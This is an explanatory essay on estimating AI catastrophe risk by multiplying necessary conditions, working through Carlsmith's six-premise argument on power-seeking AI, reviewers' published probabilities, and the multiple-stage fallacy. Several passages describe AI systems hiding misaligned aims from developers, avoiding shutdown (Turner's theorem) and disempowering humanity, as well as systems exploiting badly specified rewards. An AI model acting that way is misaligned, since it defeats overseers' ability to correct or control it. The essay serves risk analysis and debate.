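# Breaking unprecedented AI threats into necessary conditions: methods, errors and expert disagreements

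## Necessary conditions and the arithmetic of combining them

A threat model describes who or what could cause a harm, by what route, and what would have to be true for the harm to happen. Companies that build advanced AI borrowed threat modeling from computer security and national security, and use it to decide which dangers deserve tests and safeguards. When a danger has no precedent, analysts commonly split the route into conditions, estimate the probability of each, and multiply the probabilities. This arithmetic is easy to learn but harder to use well, and specialists have not settled how to do so. After a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) reported in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that there was no consensus on which kind of model suits which kind of AI risk.

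Usage of the term "threat modeling" varies a little. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, reserve it for cases with an adversary who intends harm, such as a criminal or a terrorist group. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses it the same way in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), which asks companies to state their assumptions and write out the steps an attacker must take. But Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* applies the same exercise to loss of control over an AI system, where there may be no human who intends harm. The wider sense is more useful here because both cases raise the same questions about who or what could cause the harm, by what route, and under what conditions.

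### Why there is no frequency to look up

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) notes that nuclear engineers often work from historical rates of component failure, while numerical estimates of extreme AI risks, where they exist, tend to come from consulting experts. Biological and cyber attacks have a history, but the same document describes dangerous autonomous behaviour by AI systems as "entirely novel". Smaller incidents can inform some of the conditions in a threat model, but nobody can calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe from a historical rate.

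*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) gives the standard view that people with different knowledge or beliefs may reasonably assign different probabilities to the same unique event. Outside random sampling, probability theory does not determine the right probability and only constrains how a person's probabilities relate to one another. These constraints make decomposition possible. Someone who has no idea what probability to give a catastrophe may have some idea about its parts, and the constraints then determine what those opinions imply about the whole.

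### Necessary, sufficient and typical conditions

A necessary condition is something without which the outcome cannot occur. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives the example of water and oxygen, which are necessary for human life. They are not enough to produce it, since Earth had both long before it had people. A sufficient condition is enough to bring the outcome about, though something else might have done so too. For example, a short circuit beside dry timber, with air to feed the fire and nobody there to put it out, will burn a house down, but arson can also do this.

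A short circuit by itself is neither necessary nor sufficient for a house fire. It is only typical, meaning that it appears in the usual story of how a fire starts. Typical conditions cause many errors in threat modelling because analysts usually list conditions by imagining a story and writing down what happens in it. Suppose someone models a cyber attack on a power grid and includes the step "the attackers demand a ransom", at 70%. Perhaps most attackers would demand one, but the power goes out whether or not they do, so including the step wrongly cuts the final estimate by 30%. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) leaves out steps that are not necessary for the scenario to succeed, which it calls "nice to haves". A simple test for necessity is to suppose the condition is false and ask whether the outcome could still happen.

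### The chain rule

For three conditions A, B and C, the probability that all of them hold is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

The vertical bar means "given", so P(B|A) is the probability of B if A is true, which is called a conditional probability. The rule holds for any events, related or unrelated, and in any order, although some orders are much easier to think about than others.

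Wisakanto and colleagues published a three-part version for AI, which Murray and colleagues quote. It multiplies the probability that a dangerous capability exists by the probability that someone misuses it if it exists, and by the probability that harm follows if they do. The power grid can again serve as an example, with invented numbers. An analyst gives a 60% probability that, over the next ten years, there will be AI systems that could find a way into a major city's grid. The analyst gives 50% to someone using one for an attack if they exist, and 20% to a blackout of a week or more if there is an attack. The product is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.06, or 6%.

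In 1,000 hypothetical decades, the capability exists in 600, attackers use it in 300 of those 600, and a long blackout follows in 60 of those 300.

Each probability after the first must be estimated given that the earlier conditions hold. Suppose the analyst instead used the unconditional probabilities of an attack of this kind (300 decades in 1,000, or 30%) and of a long blackout from such an attack (60 in 1,000, or 6%). Multiplying these by the 60% for the capability gives about 1.1%, less than a fifth of the correct 6%, because the product counts the doubt about whether the capability will exist three times. Multiplying unconditional probabilities is valid only when the conditions are independent, meaning that the truth of one makes no difference to the probability of the others. Jackson and colleagues write that most current AI risk models assume independence, and that the assumption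 is "rarely justified". The assumption is tempting because five quantities have ten pairwise correlations to consider, and ten quantities have forty-five.

### When the product is the probability of the outcome

The chain rule gives the probability that all the listed conditions hold. Whether that is also the probability of the outcome is a separate matter, and the link between the two is this:

P(outcome) = P(all hold) × P(outcome | all hold) + P(not all hold) × P(outcome | not all hold)

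If the conditions are jointly sufficient, the outcome is certain once they all hold, so P(outcome | all hold) is 1. If each condition is necessary, the outcome is impossible when any of them fails, so P(outcome | not all hold) is 0. Multiplying the conditions' probabilities, each conditional on the earlier ones holding, gives P(all hold), which equals P(outcome) only when the conditions are both individually necessary and jointly sufficient.

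If the outcome is a week-long blackout in which AI plays an essential part, the three conditions are jointly sufficient, because the last one is the blackout itself. But they are not all necessary, because an AI system that helps run the grid might bring it down by mistake, without any attacker. If that happens in 5% of the 940 decades in which the attack route fails, it adds 47 blackouts to the original 60, so the true probability is 10.7% and the 6% was only a lower bound.

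The error can also run the other way. An analyst who stopped at "someone uses the capability for an attack" would have a product of 30%, and for blackouts by that route this is an upper bound, because most attacks fail. And if a list is neither jointly sufficient nor made up only of necessary conditions, its product is not a bound of either kind. (A bound also inherits any mistakes in the numbers that went into it.)

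Carlsmith (2021) gives the best-known AI argument of this type in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*. It has six premises, each conditional on the ones before, for the claim that AI systems seeking power will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning human extinction or some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The premises are jointly sufficient by construction, because the sixth is that the disempowerment described in the fifth would be such a catastrophe. But they are not all strictly necessary, and Carlsmith warns that estimates based on them are "lower bounds", even for catastrophes from power-seeking AI alone. For example, one premise is that there will be strong incentives to build the relevant systems, but somebody might build them out of scientific curiosity. Another concerns systems that are at least superficially attractive to deploy, but somebody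 might deploy an unattractive one by accident. How much risk the estimates miss is a judgement call. Carlsmith evidently thinks the amount is modest, since he adds that he would be a lot less worried if he learned that one or more of the premises were false.

### Several routes to the same outcome

An analyst who finds a missing route can add it. For two routes,

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

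The subtraction prevents double counting. If the attack route has a probability of 6% and the accident route has 5%, independently, then both occur in 0.3% of cases, and the chance of at least one is 6 + 5 − 0.3 = 10.7%, as before. With more routes it is easier to work out the probability that none of them occurs and subtract it from 1:

P(A or B or C) = 1 − P(not A) × P(not B | not A) × P(not C | neither A nor B)

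Small chances add up faster than people tend to expect. Five independent routes at 10% each give 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

A model is conjunctive if several conditions must all hold, and disjunctive if any of several routes is enough. The probability of the outcome can't exceed that of the least probable condition in a conjunctive model, or fall below that of the most probable route in a disjunctive one. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a reference page on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, lists Carlsmith's argument as conjunctive and the views of Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as disjunctive. It also notes that both are simplifications. The blackout example combines the two, since it requires either capability, misuse and a successful attack together, or an accident. Engineers draw such combinations as diagrams of AND and OR gates.

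### Why careful people take outcomes apart

People often break the rule about conjunctions when they rely on intuition. Tversky and Kahneman described a fictional woman named Linda to 142 undergraduates at the University of British Columbia. Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and went on anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked the students whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the second option, which cannot be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Judging a detailed story more probable than a less detailed one that it implies is called the conjunction fallacy.

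Tversky and Kahneman tried to rule out the possibility that the students had taken "bank teller" to mean "bank teller and not a feminist". They had 119 new subjects rate each statement separately on a nine-point scale, and 82% still rated the conjunction higher. When subjects were asked which statement they would bet on to win $10, 56% chose the conjunction. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% favored the conjunction.

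The experiment most directly relevant to threat models took place at a congress in Istanbul in July 1982, with forecasters as subjects. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group, mostly professional analysts, for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The average answer (a geometric mean) was 0.14%. Another group estimated the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland *and* a suspension of relations. Their average was 0.47%, more than three times as high, even though the two events together have to be less likely than the suspension alone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, points out in the post *Conjunction Fallacy* that each group saw only one statement, so nobody could have read the statement about suspension alone as "suspension but no invasion".

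People naturally ask how likely an effect is given its cause, and a break in relations is fairly likely given an invasion. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that the forecasters anchored on this high conditional probability and did not lower it enough to account for how unlikely the invasion was. Writing out the factors in the chain rule makes the probability of the invasion explicit.

There is some direct evidence that decomposition helps. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, students estimated what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second figure can't be higher than the first, but 65% of the students made it higher. The error rate fell to 31% when students first had to estimate the share of men over 55, and to 11% when they made all three estimates as numbers of men out of 100 instead of percentages. Tversky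 and Kahneman claim only that decomposition offers "some protection", and they designed their problems to provoke the error, so these rates don't show how often it occurs in ordinary forecasting.

Decomposition also shows where two people disagree. Here are three imaginary analysts of the power grid:

| Analyst | Capability exists | Misuse, given capability | Long blackout, given misuse | Product |
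|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60% | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| Ben | 60% | 5% | 20% | 0.6% |
| Cara | 90% | 10% | 67% | 6% |

Ana's and Ben's estimates differ by a factor of ten only because they disagree about whether anyone would want to do it, so they could consult someone who studies saboteurs instead of arguing about AI. Ana and Cara agree on the total but disagree about everything else. If the capability arrived tomorrow, Ana's estimate would rise to 10% and Cara's to only 6.7%. Carlsmith gives "facilitating productive disagreement" as one of his main reasons for using numbers.

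Separate numbers are also easier to check. Murray and colleagues sent a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities from one of their models after secretly falsifying three of them, along with the reasons given for them. The expert objected to all three. This was only one reviewer in one field, but the same test probably wouldn't work on a single overall figure.

They acknowledge that breaking an attack into still narrower steps has drawbacks. Narrower steps are easier to estimate, but a modeller who lists the ways in will miss some, whereas an expert asked a broad question ("will the attackers get in?") can draw on a sense of all of them. Experts who estimate small steps may also be picturing different attacks, in which case their combined estimates don't describe any coherent attack.

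A longer list of premises does not make an estimate safer either. Carlsmith worries that people are reluctant to give any premise a very high probability. If so, every added premise lowers the product, however likely that premise really is. Yudkowsky, who had warned about futurists piling on details, calls the error that results from long lists the multiple-stage fallacy. The same takeover can therefore seem too likely when told as a vivid story and too unlikely when set out as ten stages. Some outcomes really do have many necessary conditions, though, and Carlsmith points out that cutting the list to two or three premises, or guessing the total directly, can hide how many things have to be true, so neither is obviously a cure.

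## A worked case: Carlsmith's six premises and his reviewers' answers

Carlsmith wrote his six-premise argument in 2021 as an analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funds work on AI risk. Open Philanthropy sent the draft to reviewers and asked each for a probability for every premise, and twelve agreed to publish their answers. Readers can therefore see which premises these informed reviewers disagreed about, and judge whether the list helped them find their disagreements.

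### APS systems and the six premises

The argument concerns AI systems with three properties, which Carlsmith abbreviates to APS. They have *advanced* capabilities, so they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. They *plan*, using a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. And they are *strategically aware*, which means their model can represent what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, plans but isn't strategically aware, because it models only the game. Carlsmith set the bar fairly low because he wanted a necessary condition for danger more than a sufficient one, so some APS systems might be relatively harmless.

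The danger he has in mind is misaligned power-seeking: a system tries to gain or keep power in ways its designers did not intend, because something is wrong with its objectives. These are the premises, with the short names that the reviewers' form used:

| By 2070: | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Timelines: it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
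| 2. Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in misaligned ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. High-impact failures: some deployed APS systems do seek power in misaligned ways, with over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 14% |
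| 5. Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. Catastrophe: the loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's 65% for timelines is a personal forecast that he barely argues for. He mentions a colleague's model, in which the probability of "transformative" AI by 2070 was over 65%, and the forecasting site Metaculus, where the median date for the first artificial general intelligence was then 2038. He also cites a survey that asked AI experts how likely machines were to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2066. The median answer was over 30% or over 50%, depending on the wording. He puts little weight on the exact numbers because the same experts gave only a 3% or 10% chance of full automation of labor by that year.

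On incentives, Carlsmith expects planning and strategic awareness to be necessary or very helpful for many of the tasks people want AI to do. Developers might also get these abilities as a by-product of making systems more sophisticated. The remaining 20% covers the possibility that collections of specialized tools do the work instead.

Carlsmith discusses alignment difficulty at the greatest length. With methods like today's, developers search for systems that perform well on some measure of behavior, and they neither directly control nor understand the objectives those systems end up with. But fifty years is a long time to make progress, and training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot. A dangerous system must also look attractive enough for somebody to deploy it. It could do so by hiding its aims, but Carlsmith considers deception a fairly specific behavior that developers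 will be watching for, and without it he expects ordinary tests to reveal many of the problems. He gives this premise a probability of 40%.

Carlsmith's fourth estimate goes back up to 65% because, if the first three premises hold, developers are probably building systems that are both dangerous and tempting to deploy. His main doubts are that smaller accidents would probably come first and serve as warnings, and that companies and governments have strong reasons to avoid mistakes that cause a trillion dollars of damage, or about six Hurricane Katrinas. Damage on that scale is still far short of the end of human control, and he gives a 40% chance that the power-seeking behind it would grow that far. He admits that he hasn't thought very much about the last premise.

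### How much weight the 5% can bear

Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit every premise, an adjustment he calls "especially unprincipled". The bigger uncertainty is in the premises. When he used low-end and high-end probabilities for them, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

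A range this wide is normal when six uncertain probabilities are multiplied and all move in the same direction. Lowering each of the first five by 15 percentage points reduces the result to 1%, and raising each by 15 points increases it to 17%. On questions like these, few people could justify choosing one estimate over another 15 points away.

An appendix to the report has a version with only three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again comes to about 5%. This agreement gives the estimate only limited support, because Carlsmith deliberately made his numbers consistent across versions and had grown used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

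In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Although the report was meant to show the separate estimates behind the total, his note gives only the new total, so readers can't tell whether he now expected APS systems sooner, thought alignment was harder, or had changed his mind about something else.

### Twelve other answers

Aschenbrenner's *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021) is one of the completed forms. It has a question for each premise and then one for the overall probability. These are all the published answers, the last of them from 2023, with Carlsmith's own for comparison:

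| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85% | – | 95% | 95% for the last three together | – | – | over 77% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
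| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Anonymous 2 | over 99% | 50% | – | over 80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | below 0.001% |
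| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

The highest and lowest totals differ by a factor of nearly four million. Soares, who merged several of the premises, objects to the argument's form as well as its conclusion, and in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* he calls Carlsmith's 5% "much too low". But the reviewers who expect catastrophe and those who don't do not disagree about every premise. The philosopher David Thorstad, whose total is the lowest, gives higher probabilities than Carlsmith to both the first premise and the last. Nearly all of the gap between their totals comes from Thorstad's very low probabilities for alignment difficulty and disempowerment.

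The two reviewers at 2% resemble Ana and Cara, the imaginary analysts who agreed only on their total. David Wallace doubts that APS systems will be feasible by 2070, but thinks that misaligned ones would be very likely to do serious damage. Anonymous 1, a software engineer on an AI research team, thinks the systems are almost certainly coming, but that people will very probably correct them before they do a trillion dollars of damage. If both reviewers learned that APS systems were feasible and changed none of their other estimates, Wallace's total would rise to about 17% and the engineer's to only 2.5%.

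### Where a factor of 84 comes from

Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes forecasts of AI progress, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who described himself as less steeped in the AI debate, both answered all six questions. Because each total is a product, the ratio between the totals is the product of the ratios between the premises:

| Premise | Kokotajlo | Aschenbrenner | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 77% | 25% | 3.1 |
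| Incentives | 90% | 80% | 1.1 |
| Alignment difficulty | 75% | 40% | 1.9 |
| High-impact failures | 90% | 65% | 1.4 |
| Disempowerment | 95% | 20% | 4.8 |
| Catastrophe | 98% | 50% | 2.0 |
| Product | 44% | 0.5% | 84 |

Timelines and disempowerment together account for a factor of about 15 in the difference between Aschenbrenner's and Kokotajlo's totals, and the other four premises for a factor of less than 6. If the two discussed their disagreement, they should spend little time on incentives. Agreeing on timelines and disempowerment wouldn't be enough to bring their totals together. With Kokotajlo's numbers for those two premises, Aschenbrenner's total would be about 7.6%, still far below Kokotajlo's 44%.

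Aschenbrenner's and Kokotajlo's timelines differ partly because Aschenbrenner expects strategic awareness to come late. He thinks this kind of long-range planning is much harder to build than a human-level language model, so people would have plenty of other capable AI to help them by the time APS systems arrived. Kokotajlo's median date was 2030.

On disempowerment, Aschenbrenner argues that competition usually keeps misaligned agents in check. He gives the example of Amazon: it is powerful and doesn't share all of society's aims, yet society more or less directs it. He says a rogue AI would face rival AI systems, cyber defenses and governments that could bomb its data centers. Kokotajlo sees many ways the world could miss warnings, and has little faith that it would respond well to the ones it noticed.

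Carlsmith replied to this in the text of Aschenbrenner's review. He notes that chimpanzees are powerless next to humans as a whole, even though no single human has taken over the world and humans constantly compete with one another. He also imagines many AI systems, each trying to maximize clicks on a different website and each strong enough to hold the others back. Their rivalry doesn't help people if people can't compete with any of them. The question is then whether humans, with the tools they can control, would stay competitive. Aschenbrenner is much more confident than Carlsmith that they would.

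The arithmetic is exact, but its inputs are less clean than they look in the table. In his answer on the disempowerment premise, Aschenbrenner wrote that he was mostly counting only catastrophic takeovers. He then put the probability that a takeover would be a catastrophe at 50%. If he had already left out most of the benign cases, he may have discounted for them twice. Either way, the split between 4.8 and 2.0 depends on where he put his doubts. The combined ratio for the two premises, about 9, is safer to quote, although it would still include any double discount.

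The product of someone's estimates can also differ from the total they would expect. Kokotajlo's answers multiply to 44%, but his overall answer was 65% because he distrusts estimates that multiply many stages. Ben Garfinkel's answers implied 0.4%, but he wrote in a comment under *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that he would have predicted a total closer to a couple of percent.

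### Same number, different question

Aschenbrenner accepted Carlsmith's 40% for the third premise, alignment difficulty. But he assigned nearly all of that 40% to systems that are only subtly misaligned, such as an AI that maximizes GDP and neglects opera, while Carlsmith was thinking of systems whose goals have little to do with what people care about. Their agreement on this premise is therefore partly a coincidence, and their disagreement appears two premises later, where they give different probabilities for disempowerment.

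Garfinkel and Carlsmith both put 80% on there being incentives to build systems that plan, but later found that they meant different things by planning. In the discussion under *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Garfinkel explained that a planner, strictly speaking, can improve its decision by thinking for longer, without further training. AlphaGo can do this by searching through possible continuations of a game. Without the search, its neural network plays whatever move its training favors. Carlsmith requires only that something like a simulation helps determine what the system does, which might in principle happen inside a network that never gets extra time. After several long comments, they were still comparing definitions.

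Carlsmith's incentives premise, to which he gives 80%, concerns incentives to build APS systems, which need strategic awareness as well as agency. Critics outside the reviews sometimes misread the 80% as the probability that anyone would even try to build AI agents, for which it would be far too low. In the 20% of cases where the premise fails, other kinds of AI are good enough that they are "basically the only game in town". People could try hard to build APS systems in such a world and still find that something else sold better. Carlsmith is partly to blame for the misreading, because he gives little indication of how strong an incentive has to be.

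The last premise is partly ethical, so forecasting alone can't settle it. Whether an outcome is an existential catastrophe depends on how much value the future loses, so people who agree on what would happen can still disagree about whether it counts. Aschenbrenner thinks an AI might well end up with better values than humans have. He argues that evolution, though crude, produced a sophisticated morality, so perhaps training would too. Carlsmith answers that good values, for humans, depend on what humans happen to care about, and he doesn't expect a system trained to maximize clicks to arrive at them.

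For a reader who mainly wants to know whether humans will lose control, the relevant figure is the product of the first five probabilities. That product is 5.4% for Carlsmith and 1% for Aschenbrenner, twice his headline figure. Anonymous 2's answer to the sixth premise, far below 0.1%, may come from misreading the premise, according to the published summary.

### An assumption without a premise

Carlsmith's case for the third and fourth premises relies on instrumental convergence, which none of the six premises states. This is roughly the claim that power helps with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will tend to seek it. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that its defenders usually establish something much weaker than they need.

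Thorstad separates three claims. *Goal Realization* is the claim that certain things, such as power, would make an agent more likely to achieve a wide range of goals. *Goal Pursuit* is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things. It doesn't follow from the first claim, because agents have several goals at once. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit* adds that agents are likely to pursue power so far that their success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. Thorstad thinks the argument needs this last claim, and that neither the informal nor the mathematical case for it works.

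The informal case starts from experiments in which AI systems learned the wrong goal. One system, rewarded when it saw few dry tomatoes, put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. Thorstad replies that these systems were very simple, and that a system trained on most of human knowledge understands what people want. He asked GPT-4o, which he describes as far from the best model, whether it would give everyone tumors to cure cancer faster. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

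This is weak evidence because, as Thorstad grants, a system with bad goals would have reason to hide them. A system can also know what people value without being motivated by it. Carlsmith gives the example of a sophisticated program built to lose at chess, which wouldn't start trying to win as it got smarter, even after it had learned what humans mean by "good".

Thorstad is more persuasive about the mathematics. The best-known theorem, by Alexander Turner and colleagues, concerns an agent that moves between states and receives a reward in each. It covers every way of shuffling any given assignment of rewards among the states. Under most of these shuffles, in a precise sense of "most", the agent does at least as well by moving to where more options remain open. Shutting down leaves the agent no options, so under most shuffles it does at least as well by avoiding shutdown.

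But if the designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large enough network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and from which it can never return, the same theorem implies that most shuffles favor going there. Either this is an easy solution to the problem, or a sophisticated agent would recognize the trick, in which case counting states is a poor guide to what it will do. Agents also don't get their values by shuffling. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and being able to write down the reverse preference doesn't mean he could easily have ended up with it.

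The theorem is still valid mathematics, but these objections make it much less convincing as a prediction about trained systems. They don't show that training will go well, and Carlsmith may not need anything as strong as Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. His fourth premise requires only that some deployed systems seek power on a large scale, and the fifth adds up the effects of all of them, so no system has to seek control of humanity, as in the example of the competing click-maximizers.

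In his review of the draft, Thorstad had already asked for a better argument for instrumental convergence, and he gave the third premise, alignment difficulty, a probability of 0.1%. That number alone might have suggested that he was very optimistic about engineers. The decomposition correctly identified the premise he doubted, but it took a separate paper to explain why he doubted it. Because instrumental convergence also supports the fourth premise, anyone who lowers the third for this reason should estimate the fourth as if misaligned power-seeking really were hard to avoid. This may be why Thorstad gave the fourth premise an unremarkable 30%.

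### What came of it besides the 5%

Carlsmith wanted the numbers to make disagreement productive, and the exercise did that rather well. Aschenbrenner concluded from his own answers that he thought the danger depended on either many AI systems deceiving people in a correlated way for years or an extremely sudden jump in capability. His overall estimate of 0.5% would not have identified these two possibilities by itself. He asked for technical research into both and said the results could change his estimate substantially.

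Other researchers could also use the list without adopting any of the probabilities. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, regrouped the premises and reviewed the evidence for two of the resulting claims, misalignment and power-seeking. Hadshar found strong evidence that AI systems exploit flaws in the goals their designers specify, but not that this would be severe enough to threaten humanity. Examples of systems that learned the wrong goal in training were few and open to interpretation. Nobody had yet published an example of misaligned power-seeking in an AI system, so the power-seeking claim relied mostly on conceptual arguments and formal proofs.

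Power-seeking is a separate premise in this version, which makes the effect of Thorstad's later paper easier to see. If he is right about the proofs, the case for that premise is weaker, but the evidence about badly specified goals is unaffected.

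## The multiple-stage fallacy

Kokotajlo and Soares both distrust Carlsmith's method of multiplying the probabilities of many stages. They suspect an error that Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy, which is getting too low a probability by listing many stages and multiplying badly chosen numbers for them. Yudkowsky's main example comes from American politics.

In August 2015 Nate Silver, the statistician who ran the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, published an article called "Trump's Six Stages of Doom". It listed six stages Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination, and Silver gave him at best a 50% chance at each. Six 50% chances multiplied together come to 1.6%, which Silver gave as 2%. Trump won the nomination the following year.

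### What was wrong with the 2%

Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, a reference page that restates Yudkowsky's argument, lists the stages: a free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, the early votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, a winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and an endgame. By late March 2016 Trump had passed the first four. Two more stages at 50% each would have given him a 25% chance, but traders on prediction markets put his chance at about 75%.

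Events with a 2% chance sometimes happen, so Trump's victory alone doesn't show that the forecast was bad. The gap between 25% and 75% is better evidence, and so are Silver's later numbers. Kiwiblog's *How 538 got Trump wrong* (2016) quotes Silver's post-mortem, in which he recalled putting Trump's chances at 2% in August, 5% in September, 6% in November, about 7% in early December, and 12% or 13% in early January. Nobody had voted by early January, so at least four stages were still to come. At 50% each, Trump's chance would have been 6% at most. Silver's estimate was twice that, so either he had come to think that 50% was too low for the later stages or other news had changed his mind.

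Correcting only the last two stages raises the total to only 4.7%, with 50% for each of the first four and the market's 75% for the last two together. Silver later wrote that 10% or 15% would have been "entirely appropriate" (quoted in the MetaFilter post *We didn’t just get unlucky*, 2016). To get to 12%, the first four stages would need about 63% each. That modest increase from 50%, together with the change to the last two stages, makes the total almost eight times as high.

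Silver's revised figure is not much of a benchmark either. Sam Wang, who ran a rival election site at Princeton, suggested in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened* (2016) that 10–12% was high enough to reduce the embarrassment and low enough to stay credible. He doubted that Silver would have revised the number if Trump had lost. Silver mainly blamed the lack of a statistical model, because the percentages were only "subjective odds". But *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data* (Morris, 2016) reports that he also thought there was too little history to build a model from, because the modern nomination process dates only from 1972. People who estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe have even less history to draw on.

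Adding up the candidates' chances would have exposed the problem in August 2015, before anyone voted. Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam (2016), in *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking*, point out that every candidate had to attract attention, survive scrutiny, do well in early states and collect delegates. If the same reasoning gives each of the 17 original candidates 2%, their chances add up to 34%, although somebody had to win. Silver didn't claim that the others faced the same odds, and some of his stages were specific to Trump. But Trump was leading in the polls, so it is hard to see which candidates would account for the missing 66%.

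### The argument in three premises

Yudkowsky set out his critique in a Facebook post in March 2016, when Trump still had two stages to go. Put as an argument, it runs like this:

1. People who estimate a later stage do not update enough on the supposition that the earlier stages happened.
2. They leave out other routes to the outcome.
3. They avoid probabilities close to 0% or 100%.
4. So multiplying a long list of stages tends to give a number that is too low.

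He adds that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more stages. He advises avoiding this style of reasoning altogether and says he has never used it.

The conclusion is about a tendency, so it doesn't by itself show whether a particular estimate is too low. To support that verdict, the argument needs at least one of its premises to be true of the estimate, and the resulting error to be larger than any errors in the other direction.

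### Updating on the earlier stages

The premise about updating matters most when the stages have a common cause, a single fact that makes them succeed or fail together. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a candidate has an appeal the experts have missed. He has a 90% chance of passing each of six stages if he has this appeal and a 30% chance if he doesn't. In either case, the stages are independent.

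Considered alone, each stage has a probability of 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.36. An analyst who multiplies six of these gets 0.36⁶, or about 0.2%. The correct calculation treats the two kinds of world separately:

0.1 × 0.9⁶ + 0.9 × 0.3⁶ = 0.0531 + 0.0007 = 0.054

The answer is 5.4%, about 25 times as high. Nearly all of it comes from the unlikely case where the candidate has the hidden appeal.

The chain rule gives the same answer if the analyst updates after every stage. Each success makes it more likely that the candidate has the appeal, and so raises the probability of the next success:

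| Stages already passed | Probability of hidden appeal | Probability of passing the next stage | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 36% | 36% |
| 1 | 25% | 45% | 16% |
| 2 | 50% | 60% | 9.7% |
| 3 | 75% | 75% | 7.3% |
| 4 | 90% | 84% | 6.1% |
| 5 | 96% | 88% | 5.4% |

An analyst who first thought the candidate would probably fail at the first stage should therefore give him an 88% chance of passing the last one, if he gets that far. This is difficult to do in August, when he hasn't passed any stage. Yudkowsky thinks that even people who know they need conditional probabilities raise them less when they imagine a run of successes than they would if they saw one. In this example, an analyst who raised each of the later probabilities by half the right amount would end up with 1.4%, about a quarter of the correct answer.

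AronT (2023), in *Multiple stages of fallacy*, considers this the best justification for the charge and thinks people overrate the problem of omitted routes. One reason is that a general belief, such as that change tends to come in sudden jumps, can affect someone's estimates for several premises at once. If that person then supposes an early premise is true, they may update on that premise without questioning the belief that made it look unlikely. Another reason is that people usually make these calculations because somebody disagrees with them. In the Trump case, Wang and others thought the polls already showed him winning. If he passed four stages that the sceptics expected him to fail, the sceptics had reason to trust the other side about the fifth, even if they still couldn't see what the other side had understood.

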